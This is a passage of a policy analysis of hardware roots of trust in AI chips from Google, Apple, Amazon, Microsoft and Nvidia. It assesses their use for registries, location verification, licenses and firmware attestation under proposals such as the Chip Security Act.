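Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute in 2025. They examined the hardened TPU platform as part of a 21-day review of the overall architecture. The detailed reviews that followed covered encrypted connections, the front-end server, the system that hides users' internet addresses, and the log of approved software, but not the TPU's boot ROM or firmware. The audit excluded the AMD-based platform entirely. It is therefore good evidence about the service's design but weak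 evidence about the TPU's root of trust.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copied the data elsewhere. They considered this power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware that processes readable data can always add a hidden way to extract it. A privacy service can reasonably accept this limit, but it means this evidence alone cannot support a guarantee to regulators.

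Google publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles requests. This usefully commits Google to a list of programs that it can't easily change afterwards. But a hash doesn't show what a program does, and in 2025 only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could check whether a component had been compromised. The instructions for auditors also didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys were correct, so the check would have passed with an attacker's keys. Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security.

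Some of the consultants' other evidence came directly from Google's staff. The consultants wanted to check that programs didn't save users' data when they crashed, but they didn't have permission to use Google's internal tools. Instead, they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs. An inspector with legal powers could insist on running this test personally.

Google promised in November 2025 to let experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. It announced its next steps in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has now published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to check that the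 software is authentic before sending personal data, and Google has invited privacy researchers to review the system.

This is progress, but an assessor should find out whether the new checks reach the TPU. If they stop at the front-end server, outsiders still have to rely on Google's claims about the TPU. If they include the TPU's measurements, the assessor also needs public reference values for its firmware and a way to read the code behind them.

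### Apple's more public approach

Apple has the same conflict of interest, because it built its Private Cloud Compute service with its own chips, data centers, and software. But it lets outsiders inspect more. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes all the service's binaries, the finished programs that its servers run. It also offers research tools and, through its bug-bounty program, access to live servers in a research mode. Outside experts can therefore study the programs themselves as well as their hashes.

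In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centers, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Apple keeps its own permanent ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple's software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) interpreted these precautions as a sign that Apple deeply distrusts the infrastructure it rents. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the companies also developed open-source software for the host machines so that others can inspect it.

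A regulator could reasonably ask for its own hardware register, a second root of trust that the operator doesn't control, and host software that outsiders can read. Google has already accepted these conditions for Apple, a large customer, which weakens any argument that they are impractical. However, the arrangement doesn't cover TPUs, and Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

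Apple's approach also has limits as a model for regulation. Its devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so Apple still judges its own service. Publication works partly because phones can withhold data from a server that fails the check, and a regulator has no such leverage.

### Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia

Amazon's security architecture, Nitro, combines add-in cards, a security chip on the motherboard and a small hypervisor. A Nitro card checks the server's firmware before the main processor runs, and the security chip stops customers' software from altering the firmware. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine those claims.

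Nitro protects servers that contain Trainium, Amazon's accelerator for training and running AI models, but evidence about the server doesn't cover the chip itself. Amazon announced in 2024 that it planned to extend its encrypted handling of AI data to Trainium2, the second generation. An assessor should ask whether each Trainium chip has its own fused secret and signs its own measurements. If a Nitro card attests to the accelerator instead, a valid report shows only that the card accepted the accelerator, and Amazon makes both.

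Microsoft's equivalent of Titan is Cerberus, a security microcontroller that checks firmware as it passes between flash memory and a processor. Microsoft has published the design. A Cerberus chip on the motherboard can also challenge similar chips on add-in cards, which would suit a server with many accelerators. But like other board-level roots of trust, Cerberus mainly protects firmware in storage.

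Microsoft described encrypted network traffic between chips for Maia 100, its first in-house AI accelerator. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out but doesn't prove which chip is at the other end or what firmware it is running. Microsoft also helped found Caliptra, so later Maia chips may well contain it, but a regulator should ask to see a certificate and a signed report from the model it is assessing.

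| Accelerator | Protection around the chip | Protection described for the chip | What to ask the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, sixth generation onward | Titan | Hardened platform; Caliptra for TPUs in general | Which generations have an identity key inside the package? |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro | Encrypted data handling, planned for Trainium2 | Does the chip sign its own report? |
| Microsoft Maia | Cerberus | Encrypted network traffic on Maia 100 | Does it contain Caliptra, and which ROM version? |

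NCC Group has audited Private AI Compute, Nitro and Caliptra. Its reports are useful, but the companies or projects under review commissioned them and agreed on their scope. A regulator should choose its own auditor and have it examine the accelerator's firmware first.

### Caliptra as a shared component

AMD, Google and Microsoft announced Caliptra in 2022, and Nvidia joined soon after. The four founders form its technical committee, which decides major issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance. If each has one vote, no company can pass or block a major decision alone. Anyone may contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip, but the committee decides who can use the Caliptra trademark. Independent reviewers have audited its circuit design, ROM and firmware under a program run by the Open Compute Project, a data-center industry group.

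CHIPS Alliance's roadmap gave February 2024 as the date for Caliptra 1.0, which handles identity, measurement and attestation. Version 2.0 followed in April 2025, adding signatures that should resist quantum computers and the option to manage more of the chip's start-up. The roadmap gave September 2025 as the date for version 2.1, but the first 2.1 boot ROM, which contained the flaw described earlier, came out in February 2026. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a chip contains Caliptra and, if so, which ROM version it has.

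Soon after the project's launch, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. It also expected both companies to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. These plans showed a strong commitment, but they don't confirm that any particular accelerator contains Caliptra. Neither CHIPS Alliance's overview nor Google's account of Titanium names one that does.

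Shared code makes some kinds of cheating harder. Google can't weaken the public version of Caliptra without its competitors having a chance to notice. The open-source license would still let Google build an altered version privately, although the project's rules forbid proprietary versions of the firmware. A regulator would therefore have to compare the ROM in a finished chip with the published code.

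Caliptra requires both the maker and the owner to sign its firmware, but this is much less useful when they are the same company. If Google is the maker and owner, both signatures come from Google. A regulator could ask to hold the second key, but it would then have to approve every update quickly enough not to delay urgent security fixes.

### Whether a single owner makes oversight easier

There is a good case that integrated companies are easier to oversee. A regulator can cover a lot of computing power by dealing with a few of them. Chips that never leave the company's buildings don't reach second-hand buyers or smugglers, and the company can update all of them without persuading thousands of customers. Google's data centers already have strict physical security, including metal detectors that can catch someone carrying out storage drives.

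Controls against rogue employees may also make it harder for the company to cheat in secret. Google requires several people to approve sensitive administrative actions, so a false report could involve many staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who knew about a deception had an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, if 50 people knew, but only about 10% if five did. The company could probably keep the group small by telling most of its staff that they were doing routine work.

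The case against relying on these companies' roots of trust is that all the evidence comes from the company being checked. Suppose Google sent a regulator 100,000 valid TPU reports. The signatures would prove that someone with keys certified by Google had made the reports, but not that 100,000 TPUs existed, that Google had no others, or that the reference values described harmless firmware. Without inspection, such reports are only slightly stronger evidence than a signed statement from the company.

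Concentrated ownership makes the necessary inspection cheaper. An inspector could collect public keys in the factory, choose racks at random, send fresh random numbers to the chips in them, and take a few chips away for laboratory tests. The inspector could also have an independent party build the firmware from source code and compare its hash with the one the chips report. To deceive the inspector, Google would need a method that worked on any chip the inspector might choose. Self-issued certificates would then become useful, because they would let the inspector extend what was learned from a few chips to the rest.

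A regulator needs a legal right to take samples of any accelerator that its designer never sells. By contrast, it can buy an Nvidia GPU through a third party and have a laboratory attack it without telling Nvidia.

### When TPUs leave Google's buildings

Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026) reports that Google began selling TPUs for use on customers' premises in 2026, although it still keeps most of them for itself. Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) lists nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs and trading firms, though many of them use TPUs through Google's cloud. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes the two newest systems as better suited to private data centers than to the cloud.

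When Google sells its chips to customers, the maker and the operator are separate again. A regulator can compare Google's sales records with the customer's inventory, and Google has less reason to hide what a customer does. But the regulator has more operators to oversee, and customers may resell the chips. Google may also lose control over who has physical access to the chips, and the customer may have to install firmware updates. Under an intermediate arrangement announced in December 2025, Amazon installs Trainium systems in customers' buildings but continues to run them.

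The TPU 8tx shows how much the location matters. Google aims it at regulated businesses and governments that want to run AI models on sensitive data (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). AMD's server processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centers.

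That processor belongs to AMD's fifth EPYC generation, which uses the Zen 5 design that TEE.fail defeated. In Google's own buildings, an attacker would have to get the equipment past Google's security, but a customer hosting the machine could take as long as needed to attach it. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the 8tx reduces the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' facilities. That may be true of a curious technician, but whether it is true of a determined owner depends on security details that TechRadar reports are still unpublished.

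An assessor should find out whether a TPU in the 8tx can sign a report that a verifier can check without relying on the AMD processor. If it can't, anyone who extracts the processor's keys may be able, with those keys alone, to claim that a protected TPU is present when it isn't.

Selling TPUs for use outside Google's data centers may also give regulators better evidence. When Google ran every TPU itself, it could check them against private lists of reference values. A company that puts a valuable model on TPUs in someone else's data center needs proof it can verify independently, so Google will probably have to publish more reference values to win that business.

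## Testing proposed regulatory uses against the root of trust

Most proposals for governing AI chips would use the root of trust for one of four purposes: identifying each chip in a registry, showing roughly where the chip is, stopping the chip when it reaches a limit or its license expires, or reporting to an inspector which firmware the chip booted.

| Use | What the root of trust must supply | What exists now | What is missing | How it fails |
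|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of identities | A permanent key that nobody has copied | Fused keys and Nvidia's certificates on Hopper and Blackwell | A regulator's own list of public keys, and records of resale | Chips never enter the list, or stop answering |
| Location check | A fast signed reply to a fresh random number | The key and the signature | Independent timing servers and a known signing time | Somebody copies the key to another computer |
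| Operating limit or expiring license | Firmware that the operator can't replace with an unlimited version | Signature checks | The limit itself, and documented rollback protection | The operator keeps old firmware or attacks the check physically |
| Report of approved firmware | Honest measurements and a key that depends on the firmware | Signed reports and reference values | An inspector's own random number and verifier | Approved firmware with a flaw still passes |

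### A registry of chip identities

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The article, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites one deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

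Smugglers often rely on paperwork. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes shell companies that legally import GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

A registry of public keys would make relabeling much less useful, because a new label doesn't change the key in the fuses. An inspector who finds a chip could have it sign a random number and look up its last registered owner in the registry. Second-hand buyers could do the same before paying.

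The registry also needs to record sales. CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS require notice whenever somebody exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

A chip registry requires little of the hardware, since the identity key works in every mode. But a signature doesn't show where the chip was when it signed. Suppose a shell company registers 2,000 GPUs in Malaysia and ships them to Shenzhen a month later. If the chips keep answering over the internet, the registry will still list them in Malaysia. If they stop, the regulator will have 2,000 entries for chips that don't respond, registered to a company that no longer exists.

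### Measuring distance with a signed reply

To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because, according to Transformer, its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged delay-based schemes the most promising.

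No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes $t$ and the chip needs at least $s$ to sign, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

$$d \le \frac{c\,(t-s)}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 microseconds, after subtracting the signing time, gives light enough time to travel 3 km, so the chip is within 1.5 km. Each unexplained millisecond adds 150 km. Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, but the verifier shouldn't assume that a cheat is using ordinary fiber.

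A landmark in Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a GPU in the city takes 5 milliseconds to sign and the network adds 3, the GPU must be within 1,200 km of the landmark, and therefore not in China, even without subtracting the signing time. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,450 km, which is far enough to include Shenzhen.

The verifier could subtract the 20 milliseconds only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. An operator who got the chip to sign in 10 milliseconds could make it appear 1,500 km closer than it is. A GPU in Hainan could then send a reply that seemed to come from within 450 km of Kuala Lumpur. These signing times are invented, and a regulator would need measurements from the chip's maker, including the fastest signing time under unusual clock speeds and temperatures.

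A better design would exclude the slow signature from the timing. The chip and the landmark could first agree on a secret key, as they do when opening an SPDM session. The landmark would then time only a short reply that the chip computes from that key and a new random number. This calculation can take microseconds, although the message still has to pass through the server that houses the GPU.

Delays make a chip look farther away, never closer. A slow network can therefore make an honest operator fail the check, but a dishonest operator can't pass by delaying the reply. The verifier can repeat the measurement and use the fastest result. It can also use several landmarks, since one landmark only narrows the chip's location to a circle.

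Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. By the formula, that corresponds to roughly 0.2 milliseconds of uncertainty in the round-trip time. This is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centers in the same city.

The cost seems modest next to the value of the chips. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and $25,000 a year for each of 100–500 landmark servers, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial" cost and considers timed checks the best of the remote methods, provided inspectors follow up on the leads.

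### When the key leaves the chip

The distance calculation applies to whatever device holds the key. If an operator extracts a GPU's key and copies it to a laptop in Kuala Lumpur, the laptop can answer the landmark while the GPU trains models in Shenzhen, and more accurate timing would only locate the laptop more precisely.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The idea is promising, but it would have to work for hundreds of thousands of GPUs as they heat up and age. It would also have to resist an owner who records one GPU's fingerprint and imitates it on another machine.

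If each chip has its own secret, smuggling 10,000 GPUs this way would take 10,000 extractions, unless someone finds a flaw that makes extraction easy. A distributor who wants to keep receiving chips might consider it, since missed checks would lead to an inspection. The shell company in Grunewald's account has no need to, because its owners have gone by the time its GPUs miss a check.

Location checks therefore help regulators discover smuggling sooner, but smuggled chips still work at their destination. The checks also can't show who is using a chip. For example, a Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet while the GPUs stay in their approved location.

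### Limits and licenses that stop the chip

An expiring license would deal with smugglers who cut off contact. CNAS proposed in 2024 that a security module on each data-center AI chip should check for current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current license. The module would block the chip if either was missing. The maker or a regulator would renew the license periodically. IAPS suggested that regulators might eventually lock down chips in restricted places or throttle some of their capabilities.

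The smuggled GPUs in Shenzhen would then work until their licenses ran out. The new owner could keep applying in the shell company's name, so each renewal should depend on passing a location check.

A milder alternative is to limit how many accelerators an operator can connect, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest doing if the risks justify it. This would make large training runs harder without affecting small jobs. The chips would have to authenticate one another, or an operator could hide a large cluster behind equipment that looked like a small one.

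Both uses could begin with firmware. James Petrie, a compute security researcher, first proposed an off-switch that used the security hardware already in AI chips, because this was the fastest route to deployment. CNAS likewise thought firmware updates could add early licenses to exported chips, as an extra precaution for shipments to places where smuggling was likely.

*Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such a license could support a wider agreement. An operator could renew its license only after auditors received evidence that its earlier work had complied with the rules. The firmware wouldn't have to detect a forbidden training run, which avoids the problem that probably defeated Nvidia's mining limiter.

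Like firmware expiry dates, these licenses would work mainly on new chips, because operators of existing chips can refuse the update that introduces them. Even on new chips, the limit would be only as strong as the signature check and the chip's resistance to physical attack.

### Thousands of locks instead of one

Petrie later judged that firmware-based licenses could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is the response. It would spread thousands of small security blocks through each chip, with each controlling some operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works like this:

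1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its part of the work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops again at zero.

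The blocks count operations, so they don't need a clock secured against the operator setting it back. The main design also stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker who reads every circuit still can't forge a license. The chip stops unless it receives permission. This suits the purpose better than a remote "off" command, which an operator could block with shielding.

Each block would need an estimated 40,000 transistors at most, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. To use the chip without authorization, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, which would greatly raise the cost of breaking each additional chip. The blocks wouldn't help if the attacker stole the authorizer's signing key.

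The risk to honest owners is also larger. If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would never run again. Petrie proposes backups in several places, a requirement that several parties approve each license, and licenses that last days so that a network failure doesn't stop work immediately. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which could worry the owner of an isolated data center.

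### Whether to build on the existing root of trust

Petrie's firmware proposal and the CNAS proposal both build on existing roots of trust, although CNAS wants them hardened before anyone relies on them against an adversary. CSET's preferred checks can also use keys already in the chips, and inspectors make up for some of the hardware's weakness. The RAND researchers Ansari quotes are more doubtful that current hardware can resist physical attack.

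For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne want a second processor and a secure enclosure. In their preferred design, this processor sits in the path of the accelerator's data, perhaps by replacing its network controller. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal operation, so it relies much less on Nvidia's root of trust.

The protection an enclosure must provide depends on whether the promise concerns a chip's past or future use. To prove what a chip has done, it can be enough for an inspector to see that nobody has opened the enclosure. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an operator could open the enclosure and accept the consequences. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

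Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to leading accelerator designs would take 1–4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7–3.9 years. A chipmaker that started in December 2026 would finish the transition between about 2030 and 2034. They had hoped for deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for parts inside the chip. Adding parts to finished servers would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate those parts from the accelerator.

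Much of the disagreement is about which adversary the regulator has to stop, and how soon. Existing roots of trust seem a reasonable starting point against companies that fear an inspection. The case for new hardware is strongest for a treaty between states.

### Reporting approved firmware to an inspector

Nvidia already offers much of a firmware-reporting system in Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data-center GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's remote verification service, which returns a pass or fail. According to Nvidia, these checks run daily or on demand, and operators can download reports.

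NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so operators can check what it collects, and the agent can't change the server's configuration. Both should make operators more willing to accept it. But an operator could change the agent or edit a downloaded report, so a regulator should get the GPU's signed evidence directly.

Fleet Intelligence also has a gap in coverage. It monitors Hopper GPUs, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An inspector who relied on this service would get no signed firmware result from an H100, even though the GPU can produce one.

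Daily checks would catch an operator who had forgotten a security update, but like other start-up reports, they can't show what the GPU did afterwards.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's response

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The bill is meant to keep exported AI chips out of unauthorized countries, but it leaves the method largely unspecified.

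Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law without using the root of trust. The bill also requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which favors features already in the chips.

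Rehman objects that periodic inspections give operators time to move chips before inspectors arrive, and wants random visits or very short notice. This is a good objection, since a surprise visit is the natural way to test a suspicious location report. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. An earlier version allowed 180 days.

*The Chip Security Act* would probably not introduce expiring licenses. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which blocks use outside an approved area. The group describes this clause as a ban on such features, but the quoted words only rule out a requirement.

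The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia took a different view in private. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

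Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. But Nvidia had already been building something similar. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story from December 2025, described optional software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The industry therefore has a weak case if it is objecting that nobody can build a location check. It could argue much more convincingly that nobody has shown the check will withstand a determined smuggler.

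Nvidia has since moved toward requiring the software for some customers. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, about early November 2026) covered a report that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring program to become official partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue its own visits to customers' sites.

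The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, no list of covered models and no penalty for companies that refuse. It also matters whether the GPU signs the timed message itself. If the agent measures only the server's delay and collects the GPU's signature separately, an operator could leave the server in Malaysia and forward the signature request to a GPU in China.

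Nvidia's arrangement also differs from CSET's recommendation. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the timing and reporting servers, because the companies involved have a conflict of interest. It suggests letting companies try different methods first, after which BIS could choose the ones that work.

Congress may soon require some form of checking. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act. The others would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

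The Act is close to passage but not yet law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and negotiators expected to release this one within days. The final wording will determine whether Commerce must use signed location checks or may rely on inventories instead.

### Rating the four uses

The ratings below assume that the regulator got the chips' public keys from the factory, that it inspects chips that stop responding, and that any license check was installed before sale. The careless operator breaks rules through neglect. The smuggler diverts chips for profit and has no hardware laboratory. The state has laboratories and may not mind being caught.

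| Use | Careless operator | Smuggler | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of identities | Strong: exposes lost chips and unreported sales | Partial: identifies diverted chips and their last known buyer | Weak: the state may have unlisted chips or copied keys |
| Location check | Strong: finds chips at the wrong site, if the sites are far enough apart | Partial: gives early warning, but the chips keep working | Weak: copied keys can answer from an approved place |
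| Firmware limit or license | Strong: the chip enforces the rule without a reminder | Partial to strong: diverted chips stop if renewal depends on location | Weak with current hardware; perhaps partial with embedded off-switches |
| Report of approved firmware | Strong: finds missed updates | Weak: a diverted chip can run approved firmware | Weak: a secret flaw or stolen key can produce a good report |
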